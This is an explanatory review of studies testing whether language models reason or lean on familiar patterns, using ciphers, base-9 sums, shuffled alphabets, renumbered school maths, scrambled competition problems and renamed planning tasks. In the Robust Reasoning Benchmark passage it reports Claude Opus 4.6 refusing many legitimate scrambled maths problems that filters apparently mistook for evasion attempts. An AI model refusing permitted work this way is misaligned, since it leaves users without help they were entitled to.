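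Sorting numbers also served as a control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, scoring 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending.

### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues varied the answer while keeping the task the same. They took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with odd but grammatical ones to make less likely versions, and then shuffled the words of those to make very unlikely versions. They encoded all three sets by shifting each letter 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a shuffled one.

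In the same comparison, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53% at reversing a list of words and from 83% to 28% at translating Pig Latin into English. Numbers can also be likely or unlikely answers. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29, a number people write less often than 30.

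A shift of 13 allows an unusually clean check on this explanation. Two shifts of 13 cancel out, so encoding and decoding are the same function. GPT-4 got 51% right when decoding and 21% when encoding. The procedure can't account for this difference, but the two tasks differ in whether the model has to write English or strings such as "Fgnl".

GPT-4 also made the kind of mistakes the argument predicts. When a coded sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". It turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". For a shift of 13, its answers to ordinary sentences were on average 3.4 single-letter changes away from the right sentence, so it must have decoded most of the letters. For a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some answers had nothing to do with the message, including one that was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

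GPT-4's own difficulty ratings did not predict such failures. McCoy and colleagues asked it how difficult it had found fifteen questions it got wrong, drawn from three of the tasks, and it rated every one 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

### How a common answer can outweigh the right one

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine evidence with prior expectations:

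$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

$P(\text{answer})$ is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, before considering the input. $P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})$ measures how well the input fits that answer. In a shift cipher with a known shift, only one sentence fits the message. An exact decoder would assign every other sentence a fit of zero, so the product of the two probabilities would be zero however common the sentence was. But a neural network only approximates the fit, so it gives a wrong sentence that almost fits a value slightly above zero. If that sentence is common enough, its product can exceed the correct sentence's, and the network can output it instead.

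Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the right answer contains "owl", and the same sentence with "own" is 100 times likelier as text. An imprecise decoder gives the right answer a fit of 0.9 and the wrong one a fit of 0.1. The probability of the right answer is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100} = \frac{0.9}{10.9} \approx 8\%$$

A more exact decoder gives the two answers fits of 0.999 and 0.001:

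$$\frac{0.999 \times 1}{0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100} = \frac{0.999}{1.099} \approx 91\%$$

The preference for "own" is 100 to 1 in both cases, so more exact computation should shrink the effect of likely answers without removing the preference that causes it. Ordinary test items can also be misleading, because the imprecise decoder would be right 99.9% of the time if the message really said "own".

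McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave like a system that calculates these two quantities, whether or not it does, because predicting text well amounts to solving this problem.

An unsure solver can sensibly favor common answers, even though being common is only a proxy for being correct. People do the same when they read smudged handwriting, and doing so lets a model correct typing errors. So the gap between 51% and 13% doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked the rule for a shift of 13, but suggests that it applied the rule unreliably and guessed the rest from what people usually write. There is much less sign of a rule for a shift of 10, where the answers had little connection to the input. The effects of rare answers and rare tasks are also linked, because a model with less practice at a task estimates the fit less accurately and depends more on $P(\text{answer})$.

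*Embers of Autoregression* infers the prior from its effect on accuracy. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) estimates a prior more directly. It presents random strings of letters as shift ciphers to small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, with the 26 possible shifts as the candidate answers. A random string contains no message, so every shift fits it equally well, and any consistent preference for particular shifts reflects the model's prior. However, the experiment only measures preferences among shifts, not among the sentences they might produce.

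### Does more computation remove the effect?

Writing out the steps should make decoding more accurate, because the model can then decode one letter at a time. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do this, it decoded many more messages correctly, but it still did better on common shifts and likely sentences.

A reasoning model is a harder test of the account. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning is hidden from users. On shift ciphers, o1 got 92% of the messages right when the answers were the most likely and 47% when they were the least likely. o1 also did better when the answer was likely on the other three tasks in this comparison: Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal. When the answer was unlikely, it tended to write more hidden text before answering.

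The gap on shift ciphers was 45 points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4, even though o1 was far more accurate. The two gaps may not be strictly comparable, since the sets of sentences may differ. If they are comparable, they seem to contradict the prediction that more exact computation shrinks the effect.

Part of the explanation may be that the scoring requires every word in a sentence to be right. Suppose each sentence has twelve words and errors on different words are independent. GPT-4's scores then correspond to getting about 95% of words right in likely sentences and 84% in unlikely ones, a gap of about ten points. o1's scores correspond to about 99% and 94%, a gap of about five. By this rough calculation, the effect of sentence likelihood on per-word accuracy shrank. But o1 still scores much higher on likely sentences, because it makes almost no errors on them and a few on the others. A user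 would notice that o1 got nearly half of the unlikely messages right, while GPT-4 got about an eighth.

The effect of task frequency weakened much more clearly. On the original tests, o1 was about as accurate on the rare versions as on the common ones, and it scored 99.9% on forming acronyms from second letters. Because near-perfect scores can hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list alphabetically much better than in reverse. When the coded sentences were unlikely, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. o1 also used far more hidden tokens to join second letters than first letters, even though its accuracy was about the same on both.

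This fits the Bayesian account fairly well. Extra steps let a model make up for a lack of practice, so an unfamiliar version takes more work, and errors reappear when the problem is hard enough. McCoy and colleagues suggest that fully removing the effect might require components that make no probabilistic judgments, such as a module that runs computer code.

A search found no repeat of these tests on models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how large the effects are in current models. The scores of o1-preview are a poor guide.

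### Adding in base 9

In the ciphers, the rare version is a less popular choice among equivalent options, whereas an altered-rule task replaces a rule that nearly everyone takes for granted. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed eleven altered-rule tasks for *Reasoning or Reciting?* and gave them to versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2 from 2023 or earlier.

Their simplest task is adding two-digit numbers in another base. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so nine is written "10". To add 27 and 36, start with 7 and 6, which make thirteen. That is one nine with four left over, so write 4 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 64. In base 10, the same digits give 63. Both bases use the same procedure of adding columns and carrying, but a solver that recalls familiar sums will give the wrong answer.

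GPT-4 got all of 1,000 sums right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. When told to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether GPT-4 had understood that it should use base 9, Wu and colleagues also asked it which number comes after a given one in that base. It answered 90% correctly, so ignoring the instruction can explain only a small part of the drop.

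The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on this task and some of the others, with step-by-step prompting. The last column gives its score on each task's check of whether it had understood the altered rule.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual | Altered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
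| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing three objects on a map | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Verb comes last | 76.0 | 66.0 | 95.0 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Recalling a note from a famous tune | Tune in another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

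In the map task, GPT-4 could always state the new directions, but it placed all three objects correctly only 9% of the time. On chess openings, it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Its performance fell much less on logic and grammar, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the task.

An altered task may also be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and that someone who knows a tune in one key may have to recall it in that key before transposing it. They hypothesize that people could master the changes given enough time, but they did not test people.

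Base 8 is a better comparison for base 9 than base 10 is. It differs as much from ordinary arithmetic as base 9 does, and its sums are, if anything, longer, but programmers use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9. Answering directly, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9, a gap that difficulty can't easily explain. Its base 8 score fell to 60.2% when it thought step by step, possibly because it had been recalling some of the sums and made mistakes when it had to derive them.

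### Reasoning and reciting together

Models that did better under the usual rules generally also did better under the altered ones, and problems that were easier in one condition were easier in the other. Wu and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that some skill carries over and that the models both reason and recite.

The correlations alone are fairly weak evidence of a shared skill. Four-digit sums are harder than two-digit sums in any base and for almost any method, so two unrelated methods would also produce correlated scores. Wu and colleagues note that the correlations may not be causal.

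They also compare how quickly accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. With step-by-step prompting, going from two digits to four lowered GPT-4's score from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorised sums. But a solver that applied the rule in base 9 and often slipped would show much the same decline. If it got two columns right 38.6% of the time, it should get four right about 15% of the time ($0.386^2 \approx 0.149$), close to GPT-4's 14.6%. The match is worse for three-digit sums, where GPT-4 got 32.2% right instead of the expected 24%. There are also 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, probably too many for GPT-4 to have memorised most of the sums, so its 83.4% score in base 10 suggests that it was following a procedure.

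Adding worked examples to the prompt gives stronger evidence of a transferable skill. With sixteen examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to 1,000 test sums, so GPT-4 must have solved most of them with a general method that it either already had or picked up from the examples. Much of its original failure therefore came from not using a method it was capable of using. Its accuracy in base 9 still fell short of the 99.9% it scored in both base 8 and base 10 with the same number of examples, and its gains in base 9 were levelling off.

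### Analogies in shuffled alphabets

Wu and colleagues did not establish how people would cope with altered rules, but a dispute over analogies provides a comparison between people and AI. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 undergraduates on most kinds of letter-string analogy. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, and most people answer "i j k m". Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) that the puzzles might resemble ones in the training data. They reordered the alphabet and gave the new order in the prompt, and in some puzzles they increased the step from one letter to two.

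In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran the most thorough version of this test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven alphabets for each number, and built others from non-letter symbols. If "b" and "u" trade places, "b" comes after "t", so replacing the last letter of "q r s t" with the next one in the alphabet gives "q r s b". A solver that relies on the familiar alphabet would write "q r s u". They gave such puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to 263 people recruited online, who each solved 14.

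On the simple puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high with the new alphabets, while all three models became much less accurate. If the altered puzzles were much harder in themselves, people should have struggled too. The cipher and base-9 experiments lacked this comparison with people. On more complex puzzles, the difference between people and models was less clear, because both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

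In another set of puzzles, the solver had to fill in a missing entry in a grid of digits. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed the accuracy of either people or models, though the symbols were presumably no more common as puzzle entries in the training data than shuffled alphabets were. So unfamiliar symbols alone don't make a model fail, but they may do more harm when the solver also has to keep track of a new order.

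### Whether the models failed at analogy or at counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) respond to both Hodel and West and an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argue that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly.

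To separate the two skills, they let GPT-4 write and run code. In one of their puzzles, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the solver has to change "k w b f" in the same way. The alphabet in the prompt contains the runs "q a h v g m" and "k w b f z t". GPT-4 wrote code that looked up the letters' positions, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17, and applied the same step of two to "f", which gave the right answer, "k w b t". The prompt contained no instruction to use code and no mention of positions.

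GPT-4 did about as well as the people in the study when it used code, and significantly worse when it didn't. Its error counts imply that with code it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. Because the samples are small, the first figure, 67%, has a margin of error of about 12 points. Contamination is unlikely to explain the results with code, because although Hodel and West's puzzles were online before GPT-4's training data ended, GPT-4 did almost equally well with code on a new alphabet.

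Some of GPT-4's errors also look reasonable. If "x k l y w" changes to "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet. But swapping the second and fourth letters describes the change equally well and gives a different answer to the next puzzle. Valid alternative rules accounted for 46% of GPT-4's errors with code, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data.

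One group of failures directly supports the counting explanation. With code available, GPT-4 got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence with a letter two places after the last one. In those nine, it did not use code to find the size of the step and answered as if the step were one. It did use code for this in the one puzzle it solved.

But the main comparison changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. Without code, GPT-4 was instructed to give only an answer. With code, it could reason at length and usually did, so part of the improvement may have come from writing out its reasoning. Converting letters to positions also makes the puzzle more familiar, because the web has many number puzzles with changes like 15 to 17 but very little that resembles a change from "v" to "m" in an invented alphabet. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 reasoned well because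 it could count or because the problem was in a familiar form.

Lewis and Mitchell's later paper raises another problem for the counting explanation. They asked the models to name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, and the models usually could. A puzzle with a step of one requires little more than that, since the solver can read the next letter off the list without counting. Counting is a more plausible obstacle when the step is two. A prompt that allowed written reasoning but no code would help settle whether counting is the obstacle. Lewis and Mitchell used only simple prompts and left tests of written reasoning, and of models trained for it, to future work.

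Whichever explanation is right, GPT-4 with code handled a change that GPT-4 alone could not. In the functional sense, the combined system had a more usable model of the task, partly because GPT-4 chose the tool and wrote the program itself. Its failures on extended sequences show that this advantage depended on GPT-4 identifying when it needed the tool.

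## Mathematics and planning problems reworded or renumbered

A model may fail an altered-rule task such as base-9 addition because the new rule is hard to apply. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the rule and changing only a problem's names, numbers or wording. The best-known experiment of this kind starts from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics questions that need only basic arithmetic. The questions and answers are online, so a high score may partly reflect contamination.

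### School problems with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They generated 50 variants from each template, 5,000 questions in all, and tested 25 models on the originals and the variants. They began each prompt with eight solved problems and told the model to work step by step.

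One template, in paraphrase, is:

> {Name} gets out toys for her {relative}. There are {x} building blocks, {y} stuffed animals and {z} stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to {total}. How many balls were in the tube?

The original question has 31 blocks, 8 animals, 9 rings and a total of 62, so the answer is 62 − 48 = 14. The template allows between 5 and 100 of each of the first three toys, and between 85 and 200 balls. Two variants with numbers from those ranges would be:

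- Maria gets out toys for her niece. There are 46 building blocks, 27 stuffed animals and 38 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 206. How many balls were in the tube? (206 − 111 = 95)
- Ruth gets out toys for her cousin. There are 72 building blocks, 15 stuffed animals and 64 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 279. How many balls were in the tube? (279 − 151 = 128)

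The researchers also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, and another version by adding one clause that does not. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of questions each got right.

| Model | Originals | Variants | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
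| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-trained) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-trained) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Twenty-two of the 25 models scored lower on the variants than on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

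Most of the drops are modest, and the largest, Gemma 7B's 24 points, may be a clerical error. Gemma 7B and its instruction-trained version scored 50% and 33% on the original problems, but the published results list both at exactly 25.6% on the variants, with the same standard deviation. One of these entries looks like a copy of the other.

The longer problems are weak evidence about proxies because the added clauses change the method of solution, so even a careful solver would make more mistakes on them. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. One extra clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and another gives a 25% discount on bills above $10. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell at an increasing rate as they added clauses, whereas the number of steps grew steadily.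 But they also note that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step, and o1-preview's accuracy hardly changed.

### Were the drops real?

Scores also varied between sets of variants. Gemma 2 9B's best set of 100 questions was more than 12 points above its worst, which Mirzadeh and colleagues considered a sign of fragile reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that anyone who sometimes slips in arithmetic will show such variation. If a solver has a probability $p$ of getting each of 100 questions right, independently, the standard deviation of its score is

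$$\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.79$, this is 4.1 questions. Gemma 2 9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0, which is less than this simple model predicts.

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that a true reasoner who can solve a question should solve it every time, whatever names it contains. They acknowledged that the drops were not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their standard is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, but a solver that knows the method and occasionally slips would also fail to meet it.

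Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the toy template cannot generate its own original question. The original's total of 62 and answer of 14 are both outside the template's ranges, so every variant involves larger numbers. Using separate tests of addition, they estimated how often a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, would get all three calculations right. The estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that include the original numbers. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop across all 100 questions. But the estimate comes from one template, and for Llama 3 8B the same calculation gave a difference of only 0.8 points.

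Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked both objections by running 20 of the original 25 models again. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 questions, and a model that can't solve the toy problem will probably fail most of its 50 variants. Treating those 50 failures as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that gives each question its own baseline difficulty:

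$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + u_q + b\,v$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a right answer, $a$ is the language model's general level, and $u_q$ is higher for easier questions. The term $v$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so $b$ measures whether a variant is harder than its original. Repeating the calculation 2,000 times, each time with a new random sample of the 100 questions, showed how far $b$ could differ from zero by chance.

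Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. This count does not correct for testing 20 models at once, but chance alone would produce about one such result and is unlikely to produce eight. The other 12 models may also have become less accurate, because a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected with only 100 original problems. For a model that gets 85% of them right, the margin of error on that score alone is about 7 points.

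Długosz and colleagues then measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding their base-10 logarithms, which increase by one for each extra digit. The toy problem scores 5.1 in the original and 7.0 in Maria's version. Across the dataset, the variants contained significantly larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase much. When Długosz and colleagues added number size to the statistical model, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

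The researchers also reworded the eight solved problems in the prompt, or replaced their solutions with short programs. Phi-2's drop remained when it had to explain its solution in words but disappeared when it wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests that it struggled with the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a mathematics model, showed a drop only with the original prompt, and large numbers seemed to affect them little. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these two drops except patterns learned in training.

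The evidence for proxies in this part of GSM-Symbolic comes from only a few small models. The re-evaluation included no proprietary models and none above 30 billion parameters, so it provides no evidence about the leading systems of 2024 or later. It also did not test the questions with added clauses, including the irrelevant ones, which produced the largest drops.

### Irrelevant clauses and impossible questions

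In one altered question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Irrelevant clauses of this kind lowered accuracy by up to about 65 percentage points. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85% on the original questions to 18%, and even o1-preview lost about 15 points compared with the ordinary variants. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the clause usually helped little, but it helped some weaker models a lot.

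Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. A proxy could well explain the errors. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using every number usually works, and a phrase such as "five of them were smaller" often precedes a subtraction. The GSM-Symbolic variants with new names and numbers cannot reveal this proxy, because it gives the right answer on all of them.

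But readers assume that people mention details for a reason, so someone might suspect that Oliver threw the small kiwis away. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 questions. The models' accuracy fell by nearly as much as in Apple's experiment. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 sort the clauses and kept the 117 that it judged truly irrelevant. On those questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

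Progress since 2024 can't explain this result, because the drop also disappeared for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The difference must lie in the questions. The test had 117 of them, too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points but enough to detect one of 30.

The filter may have removed too much, however. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause saying that the same bags "used to contain" a different weight last season, which most people would probably ignore in a question about this season. The two filters also often disagreed: Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. If a language model removes the clauses that language models find confusing, it may remove exactly those that expose a proxy. This is less of a worry because the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either filter, but testing the clauses on people would be a better way to decide which are ambiguous.

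Some of o1-preview's mistakes are also hard to explain as sensible readings of the question. One question gives current prices and asks what Liam should pay now, adding that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Ambiguity probably explains much, but not all, of the original effect.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, returned to the same 100 original questions and made 4,473 altered versions with a wider range of changes. Most keep the answer the same and change the wording, spelling or layout, or add irrelevant sentences, harmless padding or conflicting instructions. Golsefid measured each model's stability by giving more weight to larger changes:

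$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $m_i$ measures how much of the text changed. The second column of the table shows ordinary accuracy on the unchanged questions, and the other columns show stability.

| Model | Unchanged | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences | Padding | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
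| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

None of the four models was a leading one by August 2026, but the two strongest coped well with rewording and irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o-mini did not, but padding hurt it just as much, so it may have had trouble with longer questions in general. Conflicting instructions hurt all four. Some of these instructions were presented as commands from a system or administrator, and a model that obeys such a command may still know how to solve the problem.

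Golsefid also made some questions unanswerable, so the right response was to decline or point out the fault. The models did this 92% to 95% of the time when a question left out essential information. When a question had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so only 7% or 8% of the time. They usually carried out the arithmetic instead. Phi-4-mini, which did worst on the ordinary questions, declined or pointed out the impossible premise 47% of the time.

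In these failures, the models seem to have used the presence of all the numbers as a proxy for whether a question had an answer, which nearly always works for ordinary school questions. The prompt encouraged the mistake by asking for a final number, but the models usually declined to answer questions with missing information even though the prompt asked for a number there too. The grading may contain errors, because GPT-4o-mini did it and no person checked a sample.

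Models can also fail on short questions that have no extra clause. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) tested models on a family of questions that say how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then ask how many sisters one of her brothers has. If Alice has two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is a sister too. The researchers reported a "dramatic breakdown" on this problem even in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The models could solve similar control problems, which the researchers take to rule out simple trouble reading the sentences or the numbers.

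A model that repeats the number of sisters in the question has used a shortcut that works on many easier questions. But the puzzle became widely known after its publication, so a newer model may answer correctly only because it learned this particular trick.

### Competition problems in scrambled text

The questions in GSM8K are now too easy to reveal much about leading models. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They kept the mathematics and the answers the same and rewrote the text in 13 ways, each of which a short program can undo:

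- Three change the words, for example by inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives, or by stating that "most" will mean "least".
- Three mix the text of two problems, by line, by word or by character, and ask for the solution to only one.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words or the letters within each word.
- Four lay the text out on a grid, for example in lines that run alternately left to right and right to left.

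Every prompt included instructions for recovering the original text, except the prompts with double negatives. The researchers tested three proprietary models and five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro across the 13 changes. The open-weight models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%, and some got no problems right under certain changes. Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, fell by 47% on average.

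Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions, though they did not confirm this. Refusals fail the user, but they are not reasoning failures, and counting them as such would make Claude look about as confused by the text as the weakest open-weight model.

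The open-weight models' failures are also hard to interpret, because a model that understands the mathematics could still fail to recover the scrambled text. Scrambling splits many familiar words into unusual tokens, which may make the text harder to recover. All the models handled substituted words relatively well, whereas Qwen3 got nothing right on changes that split words into single characters, which supports this explanation. But the open-weight models also did worse on reversed text, and two of the three reversals leave words whole, so broken words may not be the only cause. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so a model that used too many tokens decoding the text would fail.

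In a further experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave the models several ordinary, unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. The text they generated for those problems seems to have interfered with solving the last one. Some of the drop in accuracy on scrambled text could have the same cause, since the models also generate a lot of text to decode a problem before they start solving it.

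Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's score depended on how the text was laid out. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when the text ran up and down the columns. Both layouts follow equally simple rules, but only the row layout keeps neighbouring letters together.

The leading models' high accuracy on the scrambled problems shows that they can decode unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show that they worked out the mathematics afresh. The 2024 and 2025 problems and their answers were online well before these models came out, so a model that decoded enough of the text to recognise a problem might have recalled the answer.

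### Planning with meaningless names

In Blocksworld, a standard test problem in AI planning, a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. It can pick up only a block with nothing on top. Suppose block A is on block B, block C is on the table, and the goal is to have C on B. The plan is to unstack A from B, put A down, pick up C and stack it on B.

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a collection of such problems for language models, along with disguised versions that replace the names of actions, objects and relations with misleading words or random strings. For example, the plan "unstack A from B, put down A, pick up C, stack C onto B" could become "feast A from B, succumb A, attack C, overcome C onto B". The prompt gives the full rules for each action, such as what must be true before anyone can "attack" an object. An ordinary planning program treats the two versions as identical,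 because it never uses the meaning of the names.

Early language models almost always failed on planning problems with changed names. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 found the shortest plan for none of 600 problems with misleading names and for 3 of 600 with random names. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions found it for 8 with misleading names and 4 with random names. Both models produced fewer working plans for these problems than for ordinary Blocksworld problems, which suggested that they relied on what the action names usually mean.

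Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati still found a large gap between ordinary and disguised problems in later models, and reported the first results for o1 in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). A fuller study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), tested o1-preview on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The model solved 97.8% with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. Earlier models had solved only a few per cent with misleading names and none with random strings.

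The renamed planning problems are better evidence than the scrambled mathematics in one respect, because the model can use the new names as given, without decoding anything. But people would probably also make more mistakes on the disguised version, since they find it easier to reason about stacking blocks than about feasting and succumbing. The gap in scores shows that o1-preview depended heavily on familiar names. Still, it scored 37.3% when the names were random strings, and plans of up to 16 steps are very hard to guess, so it could often plan without familiar names.

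These scores are two years old and probably understate what current models can do. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* came out only a few months after models had scored zero on the random strings. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) tested a method in which a model criticises its own plans, on problems that included a disguised Blocksworld. If such a method helps a model plan with unfamiliar names, some of its earlier failures came from not checking its plans.

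### What sensitivity to wording says about proxies

A drop in accuracy after rewording shows that something other than the rule affects a model's answers. It may be a proxy for the rule, but larger numbers, ambiguous clauses, refusals and trouble with decoding each caused or enlarged a drop in these experiments. Proxies remain the most plausible explanation for the lower accuracy of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral on renumbered questions, for part of the effect of irrelevant clauses in 2024, and for much of o1-preview's trouble with renamed blocks. Proxies are a poor general explanation of how language models do mathematics, because the strongest models lost little accuracy in most of the newer tests.

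The lack of a drop is also limited evidence of understanding, because a proxy still works after many of the changes. In every variant of the toy problem, the new balls bring "the total" to some number, so a solver that had only learned to subtract everything else from "the total" would get them all right. GPT-4o's score of 94.9% on the variants makes it unlikely that it was reciting remembered answers, but it could still have relied on phrases like this one. Questions on which the proxy gives a wrong answer, such as those with irrelevant numbers or impossible premises, are more revealing. o4-mini still failed on the impossible premises, though it had done well on nearly everything else.

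Stronger models may also be less sensitive to wording because their training data contain more wordings. A developer can use templates like Apple's to generate millions of renumbered school problems. A model trained on them would do better on such tests, either because it had learned the rule from the variety or because the test items were no longer unfamiliar. The difference hardly matters to a user with ordinary school problems. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to test models on situations that stay rare in the training data no matter how many ordinary problems a developer adds.

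## Chess positions that do not arise in play

Chess has roughly $10^{43}$ legal positions, and players have recorded only a tiny fraction of them. Even if a developer added every recorded game to the training data, nearly all positions would still be missing, although the same rules apply in every one. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses this to test models at three distances from their training data without access to the training text.

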